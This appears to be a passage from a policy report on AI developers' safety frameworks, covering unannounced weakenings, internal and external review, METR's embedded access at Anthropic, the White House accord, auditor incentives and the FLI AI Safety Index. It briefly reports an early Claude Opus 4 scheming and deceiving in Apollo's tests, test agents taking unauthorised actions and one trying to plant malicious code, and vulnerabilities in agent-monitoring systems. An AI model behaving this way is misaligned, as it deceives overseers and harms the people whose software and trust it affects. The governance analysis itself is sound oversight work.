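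The finding that three-quarters of changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them is based on 306 changes across all twelve pairs. Zhu counted 230 of these as weakenings. Eight of the 230 only moved a commitment to another document, but leaving them out does not change the percentage. Zhu also counted changes as weakenings if they strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another, and without these mixed cases the share is 70%. The calculation excludes the 173 new commitments that developers added. Changes to existing commitments therefore usually weakened them, but this does not mean that three-quarters of all changes weakened the frameworks as a whole.

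Under the strict measure, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings were silent. Under the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%. Developers were thus about as likely to mention the subject of a weakening as that of a strengthening, but less likely to make the weakening itself clear. Zhu warns against reading this pattern as concealment. The people who write a changelog may be keener on the new measures they have championed. Vaughan's work on NASA suggests another innocent explanation, that specialists record the changes they intended and nobody sees the whole. That would explain many omissions, but not why weakenings were described less clearly than strengthenings.

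A version of Claude did the first round of coding. Zhu checked 244 of its decisions individually and a sample of 45 from the rest, then had the model repeat all the coding three times and re-examined every commitment on which any run differed. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty. Their coding closely matched Zhu's on which changes were material and in which direction. On whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent, agreement was about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

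Most of those disagreements were about the line between announced and partly announced. The line between partly announced and silent had caused trouble earlier, and the re-examination cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30% but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%. The finding that readers miss more than half of the changes is therefore more reliable than the exact lenient figure. There was no second human coder, so Zhu both wrote the rules and settled the disputes. Anthropic, one of the companies under study, also made all the AI coders. Zhu has published the files and the coding, so anyone who suspects an error can compare the two passages.

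Zhu also had nothing to compare the 64% with, such as figures for banks' risk policies or airlines' safety manuals, so the study cannot show that AI developers are worse than other companies at describing their revisions.

### A duty to list every change

California requires developers to justify material changes, and the EU Code requires them to explain how and why a framework changed, but a developer can meet both duties without identifying each commitment it altered. The list that Zhu wants the law to require would close this gap by recording every material change to a commitment and whether it made the commitment stronger or weaker, in a form that readers can check against the text. Alder's list might include the entry "Safety tests: from every three months to every six months (weaker)". Such lists would help anyone who scores or audits frameworks, because an auditor who sees only the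 latest version accepts every unannounced weakening as the new starting point.

Developers could still weaken their commitments. Meta had a rule against releasing models that reached its "high" risk threshold, but in April 2026 it began to allow their release with sufficient safeguards. It recorded the change in its changelog as going from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Critics may think the new rule is worse, but they could start arguing about it immediately because they didn't have to discover the change themselves.

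A developer's account of a revision should list the changes, however long the account is. Anthropic's account of its February rewrite ran to more than 14,000 words. In general, developers that itemised more changes left fewer unmentioned, and word count mattered less, though eight revisions are too few to be sure. A marked-up copy, or "redline", shows every edit. Anthropic has published one for five of its revisions, but not for the February rewrite, its largest. Zhu traced one of the five revisions and found that the redline showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's two written summaries missed two of them.

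Zhu thinks a redline would satisfy the proposed duty. But a redline gives a corrected comma the same prominence as a removed safeguard, and readers have to work out whether each change strengthens or weakens a commitment. A developer that published both a list and a redline would save readers that work and let them check the list against the redline.

Outsiders also need access to earlier versions of a standard. Anthropic's separate compliance framework has an itemised changelog, but the company has taken the three earlier versions off its website, so outsiders cannot verify the entries. Meta replaced its framework in early 2025 without changing the version number. The original covered models that matched or exceeded the most capable ones available, while the replacement covered only those that exceeded them. Two people who downloaded "version 1.1" a few weeks apart could have disagreed in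 good faith about whether it applied to a particular model.

A developer would still decide which changes were material, and it might leave out an embarrassing one. But if it has published a list that is supposed to be complete, anyone can prove the omission by comparing two documents. It is much harder to show that a general essay about a revision has left something out, because nobody expects an essay to mention everything.

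## What do internal and external review add?

Critics can read a developer's published framework to learn what it promised to do before a release, but usually only its staff know what it did. In internal review, people at the company examine a safety decision they did not make. In external review, outsiders with access to the evidence do the same. Either can reveal what the company knew and why it went ahead, which is hard to learn from a system card.

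### What goes into the file

Suppose Alder's framework requires a risk officer to read the test results and sign a written decision before each release. A critic later obtains the file on one model, which contains a report that a filter failed in a fifth of trials, a memo in which the officer asks for two weeks to fix it, and an email in which the chief executive orders the release for the next morning. The critic can now prove that Alder knew of the fault, that its officer expected to fix it soon, and that the chief executive decided not to wait. Outside tests alone would have shown that the filter was inadequate, but not that anyone was to blame.

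The file also lets the critic check whether Alder followed its own procedure. If the officer signed three days after the release, Alder broke its rule, and the critic can see that without understanding virology. Anthropic promises to commission a similar outside check, about once a year, of whether it followed its policy's main procedural commitments. The check does not cover outcomes. A clean result would mean that the right people signed at the right time, though they might still have made a bad decision.

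Good records expose a company to risk because a prosecutor or plaintiff can demand them. Its lawyers may therefore advise staff to write less down, or may run the review themselves, since courts generally protect confidential legal advice. Critics should not assume that a company with an embarrassing file is worse than Birch, which has no file because it never asked anyone to review its decision, and so cannot show that it took any care.

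Few of these files become public, but some people who don't take part in the decision see them. OpenAI's framework allows employees to request a summary of test results and of its safety group's recommendations. Anthropic shares its complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. Until July 2026 it promised the complete reports to all staff with regular clearance, who now get a version with minimal cuts. Outside reviewers can also use internal records. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evaluators had a draft of Anthropic's internal review, five passages missing from the public report, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

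### Who can stop a release?

Companies use several kinds of reviewer, and their powers differ a good deal:

| Reviewer | Who usually appoints it | What it sees | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory group | Management | Test results and planned safeguards | No, it only recommends |
| Risk officer | Chief executive or board | The same, plus daily work on safety | Only if company rules require the officer's approval |
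| Internal audit | Management, ideally with the board's approval | Records of how people made earlier decisions | No, it reports whether they followed the rules |
| Board committee | The board | Mostly what management brings to it | Yes, if the board has given it that power |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff appointed by the company's leadership, reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and may reject the advice. Above them is the board's Safety and Security Committee, which since September 2024 has had the authority to delay a release until OpenAI has dealt with safety concerns. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in 2025 that he could not say whether it had ever used this power, because its proceedings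 are confidential.

OpenAI's leaders can override the advisory group, which is not a fault in itself. Somebody has to decide, and advisers who are not responsible for the launch schedule may find it easier to be frank. But OpenAI has not promised to tell the public when its leaders reject the group's advice, so critics may not know when to ask for an explanation.

Anthropic gives more power to a single person. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, interprets the policy where it is unclear and receives reports of breaches. The officer and the chief executive together decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do next, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. The board and the trust have to approve the assessment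 in advance only when Anthropic relies heavily on a comparison with its rivals.

Stelling and colleagues credited Anthropic for describing such a post in detail when most developers had none. But the officer helps make the decision, so by the definition above someone else has to review it. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's safety arguments, does some of this work. The current officer, Sam McCandlish, is one of Anthropic's founders. A founder can say no to a chief executive more easily than a new employee could, but is less likely to see the company as an outsider would.

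Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 named three councils that might review its plans once a model came close to a dangerous capability, including an AGI Safety Council. Later that year the company replaced them with the "appropriate governance function" that Zhu noted, so a critic can no longer show that the company broke its framework by leaving out a council. xAI's framework of August 2025 provided for "risk owners", each responsible for an area such as cyberattacks or loss of control. A critic therefore knows whom to hold responsible, but xAI did not name anyone who had to approve a release or check the owners' work.

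### When a review counted, and when it did not

In the spring of 2025 Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. In Apollo's tests, this version schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally. Anthropic trained the model further before releasing it that May, and published Apollo's advice in the system card. Anthropic might have made the same changes anyway, since its own staff had noticed related problems. The evidence that the final version was better also came mainly from Anthropic's tests.

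Reviewers more often change what a company writes than what it releases. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its original review of part of an Anthropic Risk Report along with an updated version, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report roughly as anticipated in the update. Such corrections help readers, but they do not prove that the company handled any model differently.

Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve major releases. In June 2024 *The New York Times* reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it. Because Microsoft had broken a procedure it had agreed to, critics did not have to prove that the test hurt anyone.

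OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024 is harder to judge. *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said that it had not cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for its teams. If so, the reviewers did everything the rules required. But it is very awkward for reviewers to report a problem when their company has already set the launch date and sent out the invitations.

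### Can a company set up review for show?

A company that picks its own reviewers, decides what they see and keeps their conclusions secret can easily arrange a review that never constrains it. It can then tell the public that its safety group examined the model, a reassuring statement that may mean little. Honest reviewers can fail too. If they trained in the same field as the developers, own shares in the same company and have worked beside them for years, they may see the same risks as normal, as NASA's engineers did with the O-rings.

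A critic can look for features that reduce this problem, though nothing removes it entirely. Reviewers should not lose pay or promotion by delaying a launch. Employees can only be partly independent in this sense, which is why the boards of large banks often decide the chief auditor's pay. Reviewers also need the evidence itself, not just a summary from the people who want to go ahead. The senior NASA officials who gave final approval for Challenger's launch did not know about the Thiokol engineers' objections.

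Someone in the process must also be able to stop a release. If a model is released unless the reviewers object, they can run out of time, as OpenAI's testers nearly did with GPT-4o. If the release requires their approval, a late test delays the launch instead. A company can protect its reviewers further by not announcing a launch date until they have finished.

Reviewers' advice is harder to dismiss if a chief executive has to give written reasons for rejecting it. He has to think of an explanation, and his board or a court may later read it. Daniels's conditions for a fair process would also require him to publish it, except for details that could help an attacker.

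Outsiders would still struggle to tell why a committee has never stopped anything. The company may fix every problem before the committee meets, or the committee may approve whatever it is shown. Kolter's answer leaves both possibilities open. A yearly count of how often reviewers asked for changes, and how often management refused, would help outsiders tell which is happening without revealing anything about the models.

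### Employees who object

Employees who disagree with a decision need a way to say so without losing their jobs. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and had threatened to take back shares they had already earned if they refused. Sam Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from those agreements. Until then, critics could hardly treat former employees' silence as evidence that nothing was wrong.

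Anthropic's staff can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, to at least one executive who does not report to that officer, or, if the complaint is about the officer, to a member of the board. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, document its findings, protect the employee from retaliation and update the board every quarter, including on complaints it could not substantiate. If it confirms a breach that creates a serious safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and "may" tell the public, so an employee's complaint can lead to a correction that outside critics never hear about.

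California's SB 53 gives employees the right to complain to the state's Attorney General, and a company cannot stop them from doing so. The act also requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous complaints, send the person who complained a monthly update and report to their officers and directors every quarter. But the act protects only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, so a salesman who learned that Birch had faked a test result would have to rely on more general whistleblower laws. In the European Union, whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

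Whistleblowers can be mistaken, or may have seen only part of the evidence. In such cases, a good internal record protects the company, which can use it to show an investigator what its reviewers considered.

### METR moves in

External reviewers do not depend on the company for their careers, but they usually see less than internal reviewers do. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that external reviewers often get limited access to models, little information and little time. The EU Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

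In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Its solution is to show the evidence to outsiders, who then publish their conclusions. On 15 October 2026, it gave a team from METR, which evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wants such evaluators to have expertise, including an understanding of how tests can give misleading results, and to be independent, which rules out owning shares in the company they evaluate.

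Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's staff can talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. The team is not allowed to see customers' data, legally privileged material or the details of how Anthropic designs its models. The exception for privileged material is understandable, but it could become large if Anthropic's lawyers took over more of its safety reviews.

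METR may publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information only if it falls into narrow categories defined in advance, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports. METR may publicly describe the cuts, without revealing their contents, and say whether it thinks they were justified. Readers can therefore learn that something is missing and whether METR objected. According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, but Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

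Anthropic plans three tiers of access for external evaluators, with METR alone in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without permission but see less than METR does. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A critic who reads a favourable finding should therefore check which tier it came from.

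### What outsiders found

There is already good evidence that outsiders notice things insiders miss. According to METR's list of its work, one of its employees spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI in October and found more.

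METR also checked what Anthropic had told the public. In a review published on 5 November, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because of AI itself. It concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in Boston 25 News, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The public report alone could not have supported this conclusion, which METR reached after seeing internal data and interviewing staff.

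The same review shows how much redactions matter. Anthropic's cuts kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates. McCandlish acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, but replied that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. This is a plausible reason, since information that speeds up every developer could increase the danger. It also means that the public has to trust METR's judgement about the part it cannot see. (McCandlish pointed out that this review was separate from the new embedded team.)

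Giving external evaluators access can create security risks. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to publicly available models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator with employee-level access to several developers would be a tempting target.

Anthropic compares the METR arrangement to the supervision of large banks, where regulators station examiners permanently. But bank examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change its conduct, whereas METR can only publish its findings. Examiners who work alongside the people they supervise can also become less willing to challenge them. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a professor of finance, to find out why its supervisors had not been more effective. He reported in 2009 that they had been too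 deferential to the banks and that staff feared speaking up. Six METR employees who spend every day in Anthropic's offices may feel the same pressure to defer, and rotating them would help.

The timing also limits what external reviewers can prevent. Anthropic's policy is to send a Risk Report to outside reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and to ask for comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved it. Anthropic hopes reviews will be finished before the board and the trust consider a report, but has not promised this. Embedded evaluators could raise concerns much earlier because they can follow the work as it happens, but Anthropic would still be free to ignore them.

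A developer can also choose which outside evaluators get access to its models. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. No law required it to. Some of the institute's own tests had recently gone wrong. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and that one had tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic prudently paused some outside cyber tests after that episode, but the episode would not by itself justify withholding a model from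 every other kind of test.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of protection. Each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them, and an independent board committee that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

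Trump called the accord "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it has no legal force, no penalties and no agency to supervise it. A critic can still use it like any other public commitment. If a signatory has no outside auditor by the agreed date, the critic can say it broke its commitment without having to argue that an outside auditor is a good idea.

The dates came on 3 December, after officials met the companies, with SpaceX representing xAI. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also aim to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance. The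 companies will therefore hire auditors up to a month before settling the minimum standards for what the auditors are to check.

### What can an auditor certify without standards?

Even without agreed standards, an auditor can establish facts, such as whether a monitoring system was on throughout November, and can check whether a company followed its own framework. But without a standard of adequacy, a certificate that the company's safeguards are adequate would be only the auditor's opinion. GAO's auditors likewise need criteria before they can report a shortfall.

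The accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, asks auditors to assess whether controls are "operating as intended". This makes the company's own intention the standard. Suppose Alder designs a monitor to catch 99% of its agents' unauthorised actions and it catches 95%, while Birch designs one to catch 10% and it does. An auditor who applied the phrase literally would fail Alder and pass Birch. The auditor could avoid misleading readers by publishing both the targets and the results, which would show how low Birch's target was.

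Audits can begin before standards are complete. American accountants certified companies' books for decades before they agreed on common principles. In the early 1930s their professional institute and the New York Stock Exchange worked out a form of report in which the auditor said whether the accounts followed accepted principles, and more detailed rules came later. AI auditors could likewise help develop standards if they published their methods and the problems they ran into. Under the accord, however, the companies will meet to develop the standards, and they have an interest in choosing ones they already satisfy.

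Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are not yet any standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. It also says that the evaluators do not reduce Anthropic's responsibility for its models. Approval from outside evaluators would therefore be a poor excuse if one of those models caused a disaster.

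### Who pays, and who chooses?

Accenture, a consulting firm that also helps businesses adopt AI, will evaluate Anthropic's models through its AI business, Faculty. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. An auditor that wants its client to hire it again has a reason to avoid reporting bad news.

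An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how large this effect can be. Polluting factories there had to have their emissions audited, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) randomly assigned auditors to about half of 473 factories. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others might repeat their measurements. They were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited later polluted less. Because the researchers changed the assignment, payment and checks together, their main result does not show how much each contributed.

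The six signatories of the accord could copy part of this immediately by paying their auditors from a shared fund. Assigning auditors at random would be harder, because few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. Anthropic has taken a smaller step by requiring the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. Its policy also excludes reviewers with a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there, and warns against teams that get all their income from AI companies.

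METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, but it depends on them for continued access to their models, which they let it use for free. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* admits that the need for good relationships with companies affected its work. METR offered participants a "silent exit" from the exercise, objected to relatively few redactions and in some cases refrained from making an unflattering claim. Few evaluators are this candid, and the admission gives readers reason to think that METR's public criticisms may be milder than its private ones. A legal right of access would make evaluators less dependent on companies' goodwill. The EU's AI Act already allows the European Commission to appoint independent experts and demand access to a model on their behalf.

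Some officials suspect evaluators of the opposite bias. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the Trump administration long distrusted evaluators because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". An evaluator can answer such suspicions by publishing its methods so that others can repeat the tests. Using more than one evaluator also helps. If METR and Accenture, which have different funders and outlooks, examined the same safeguard and both found it weak, Anthropic could not easily blame the result on the reviewers' sympathies.

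## Does it matter who is criticising?

A company can answer criticism by attacking the critic, but that doesn't show that its safeguards are adequate. The critic may be a rival after its customers, a former employee with a grudge or a campaign group that wants to shut the whole industry down. But if a rival's chief executive says that the company released a model without testing it, the rival's motives don't affect whether that is true.

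Whether Alder is entitled to blame Birch is a separate question. Philosophers call this entitlement "standing", and people can lack it even when everything they say is true.

### "You did it too"

In *Casting the First Stone* (2006), the philosopher G. A. Cohen discussed an Israeli ambassador who had said on British radio that no grievance could justify deliberately targeting civilians. Without defending terrorism, Cohen asked whether the ambassador was in a position to condemn it. He described two replies that can discredit a critic without denying that the act was wrong. The first is that the critic has done the same or worse, and the second is that the critic shares responsibility for the act, for example by having left the other side no better way to pursue a just complaint.

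If Alder condemned Birch for rushing a release, Birch could reply that Alder cut its own tests short last spring, or that Alder started the race by announcing its model early. Either reply would embarrass Alder. But a journalist with no model to sell could make the same criticism, and Birch would then have to discuss its own testing.

People also dismiss critics by telling them to mind their own business. That is a fair answer to someone who condemns a stranger's marriage, but a poor one from a frontier developer, whose models could harm people who have never used them.

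R. Jay Wallace argued in 2010 that hypocrites fail to treat others as equals. Everyone has an interest in avoiding blame because it is unpleasant. As *The Commitment Account of Hypocrisy* summarises his argument, hypocrites shield themselves from the criticism they direct at others, and so treat their own interests as more important. (Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller have pointed out that this explains only why hypocritical blame is wrong when people express it, but criticism of AI companies is nearly always public.) For Wallace, blaming others commits critics to examining their own conduct. Alder can therefore regain its standing by admitting that it cut its tests short and accepting the same blame.

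A company that criticises another for something it does itself is applying a standard unequally. The remedy is to hold both companies to that standard, because accepting "you did it too" as a defence would excuse both.

*Hypocrisy and Moral Authority* (Isserow and Klein, 2017) argues that hypocrites undermine their own claim to moral authority. The more the audience has to trust the critic, the more this matters. If Alder says that Birch has published no system card, anyone can check, so Alder's authority is irrelevant. But if Alder says that Birch has a careless culture, people have to rely on Alder's judgement and honesty, and its hypocrisy is a good reason to doubt both.

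A critic's own conduct may also suggest that its standard is impractical, as when Alder knows the business and still doesn't do what it demands of Birch. Yaure argues in *Why does possessing standing to blame matter* that challenges to a critic's standing are valuable because they start a conversation that helps both sides understand the alleged wrong. Alder and Birch might discover that both had cut tests short because they announced launch dates too early.

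Such conversations can also continue indefinitely. A later article, also called *Casting the first stone*, argues that Cohen had no standing to condemn Israel's condemnation, because his own condemnation was ungrounded and motivated by anger. Someone could now question that author's standing too. Some philosophers, including Macalester Bell, doubt that critics need standing at all. Readers can judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough without settling that dispute, but they still need to know how well informed a critic is and what might bias the critic's judgement.

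### What critics know and what might bias them

Employees of rival companies know what is feasible. When researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic condemned xAI over Grok 4, they were asking for a kind of report that their own colleagues regularly wrote. But their employers compete with xAI, and criticising a competitor is much safer than criticising one's own boss. A rival's employee is therefore most credible when admitting something awkward about their own company, as Anthropic's Samuel Marks did in that dispute. Employees also don't control their employers, so OpenAI's own missing system card weakened the company's standing to complain about xAI more than it weakened that of its researcher Boaz Barak.

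Former employees often have the best evidence, because they attended the meetings and read the memos. But their knowledge goes out of date, and they may be resentful or want to justify leaving. Those who still own shares have a financial incentive not to criticise the company. Former employees who speak out are also unrepresentative of staff, because people who resign in protest are more likely to publish their views than satisfied colleagues who stay.

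Fear keeps some other former employees quiet. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic and Meta said their whistleblowing policies protect former employees from retaliation. OpenAI listed current employees, contractors and several other groups as protected, but not former employees. The index's reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids someone to speak ill of the company. The public therefore can't judge how many former employees are worried by counting those who complain.

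A company can also accuse a former employee of complicity. David Robinson, who called OpenAI's culture broken, had overseen many of its safety reports. If the launches those reports covered were careless, he may share the blame. But the same work makes him a useful witness, and a rule that silenced everyone who had taken part would leave the public with hardly any.

Campaign groups don't own shares in the companies or depend on them for jobs. They can spend weeks comparing documents that few customers read, which is how the Midas Project noticed that OpenAI had released models without assigning them risk tiers. But campaign groups rarely know what happened inside a company. They also tend to start from a policy they want, and alarming findings bring them more attention and donations than reassuring ones.

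Independent researchers who have friends at the companies, or receive money or access from them, usually understand the technology better than campaigners do. They can also ask an acquaintance what a vague sentence in a system card means. But they may become too lenient, and some members of the AI safety community complain that this has happened. Many researchers know people at OpenAI and Anthropic and consider them competent and well-meaning. These critics say the researchers therefore ask for minor clarifications when they should be asking why a company went ahead, and praise essays about risk that the company gave up almost nothing to publish.

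There is some evidence for this, such as METR's admission that it sometimes refrained from making an unflattering claim. But Oliver Habryka and Zvi Mowshowitz, who belong to the same community, wrote some of the harshest criticism of Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. Hostility is not a good remedy for leniency either, because if researchers were hostile to every company whatever it did, their criticism would be arbitrary and would fall mostly on the companies that disclose the most. They could instead give companies credit in proportion to how much they give up by taking a step. Letting outside evaluators publish without permission, or supporting a law that would hurt the company's own business, is better evidence of good faith than an essay.

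### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety in an index, is also a campaign group. Axios' report on the latest index, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI. If a campaign group can judge companies without being arbitrary, this index should show how.

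The fourth edition (Summer 2026) covers nine companies. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators, such as whether a company runs a bug bounty programme or has a policy on military use. They grouped the indicators into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing.

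Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford. The scale is absolute, so every company could get an A or every company could fail. For risk assessment, an A requires comprehensive, state-of-the-art tests with independent review, and an F means there is no credible assessment. Each reviewer decided how much each indicator should count within a domain. The institute converted the letters to numbers (4.0 for an A, 0 for an F), averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domains.

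The table compares the results with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous December. Z.ai was formerly called Zhipu.

| Company | Winter 2025 score | Summer 2026 score | Summer 2026 grade | Answered the 2026 survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | Yes |
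| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | Not included | 0.33 | F | No |

The report's tables give OpenAI a C, but its text gives the same 2.28 a C+. The C is correct by the report's own method, which treats each letter's number as the minimum score for that grade, and a C+ starts at 2.3. Small differences like this one affect several of the headlines. If the institute had rounded each score to the nearest letter, Anthropic would have a B- and only Mistral would have failed, but the report emphasises three failures on three continents. OpenAI's fall from a C+ to a C reflects a drop of 0.03. Between the two editions, two reviewers left, one joined and the institute added two indicators, so a change that small isn't reliable evidence about OpenAI.

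### Can a campaign group grade fairly?

The institute does well on several of the tests for arbitrariness. It publishes its standard, including what each letter grade means. It kept all 35 indicators from the previous edition, so most companies had months to learn what the reviewers would look at. Every reviewer received the same kind of evidence about each company, along with an explanation of Chinese regulation so they wouldn't judge Chinese companies purely by American habits.

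It also publishes the evidence, which lets outsiders find mistakes. The evidence on current harms includes HELM Safety, a set of five tests from Stanford. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.00 on one of them, a multiple-choice test of social bias. Random guessing would get about a third of the answers right, so the zero probably comes from a technical fault, and Gemini's average of 0.87 leaves it out. Mistral's model scored 0.14 on the same test, also worse than guessing, but its average of 0.67 includes that result. Without it, Mistral would have about 0.8, level with DeepSeek and Z.ai. (The 0.14 may reflect real bias. Mistral also came last on the other three sets of benchmarks, so its F for current harms would probably stand.)

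Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. Openness may have lowered Mistral's score, because one indicator measures whether users can remove a model's safeguards. But Z.ai also releases the weights of its best model, and it got a C- for current harms. Openness also doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the safety framework it promised at Seoul.

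The institute says it chose reviewers who had expertise and no conflicts of interest, but it doesn't define a conflict. A reviewer with no financial ties to the companies may still not be neutral about them. Axios points out that several reviewers share significant concerns about advanced AI. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, an advocacy group whose general counsel had publicly disputed OpenAI's reading of its own safety framework. Concern is not in itself a bias, since it may come from studying the evidence, but a panel of worried people may well grade more harshly than other experts would. That would lower all nine scores, so Anthropic's ranking above xAI is more trustworthy than its grade of C+.

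The indicators for information sharing are the hardest to defend. Under one of the ten, companies earn credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The institute organised that statement itself, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), confirms this and quotes Russell, who signed the statement and later helped to grade the companies.

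However, the index describes the statement as an open letter from a broad coalition and does not mention the institute's role. In its survey, the institute asks companies to disclose their financial and governance ties to outside evaluators. Companies could fairly reply that the institute should have been equally open about its own connection to the statement.

The indicator also doesn't measure safety practices. A company may refuse to sign because it thinks a ban is unworkable, or sign despite having poor safeguards. Z.ai's chief executive was the only one who signed, and the reviewers still gave the company an F for existential safety.

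Another indicator gives companies credit for answering the institute's own survey. This one is easier to justify, because the institute uses the survey to request information that companies often don't publish, and then publishes the answers. But a company that had already published all of that information on its website would still lose credit for ignoring the survey. Between the two editions, Meta began answering and rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI stopped and fell from fourth to seventh. The survey is unlikely to be the main reason, because Meta had also published more tests and a fuller framework, and reviewers gave xAI an F for current harms after reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of children.

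These two indicators probably made little difference to most of the results. If a reviewer weighted all ten equally, raising one from an F to an A would add 0.4 to the information-sharing score and about 0.07 to the overall score. That could not explain Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, especially since both answered the survey and neither company's leaders signed the statement. But the two indicators could easily have determined the order of Z.ai, which got credit on both, and Alibaba Cloud, which got none, because only 0.01 separates them.

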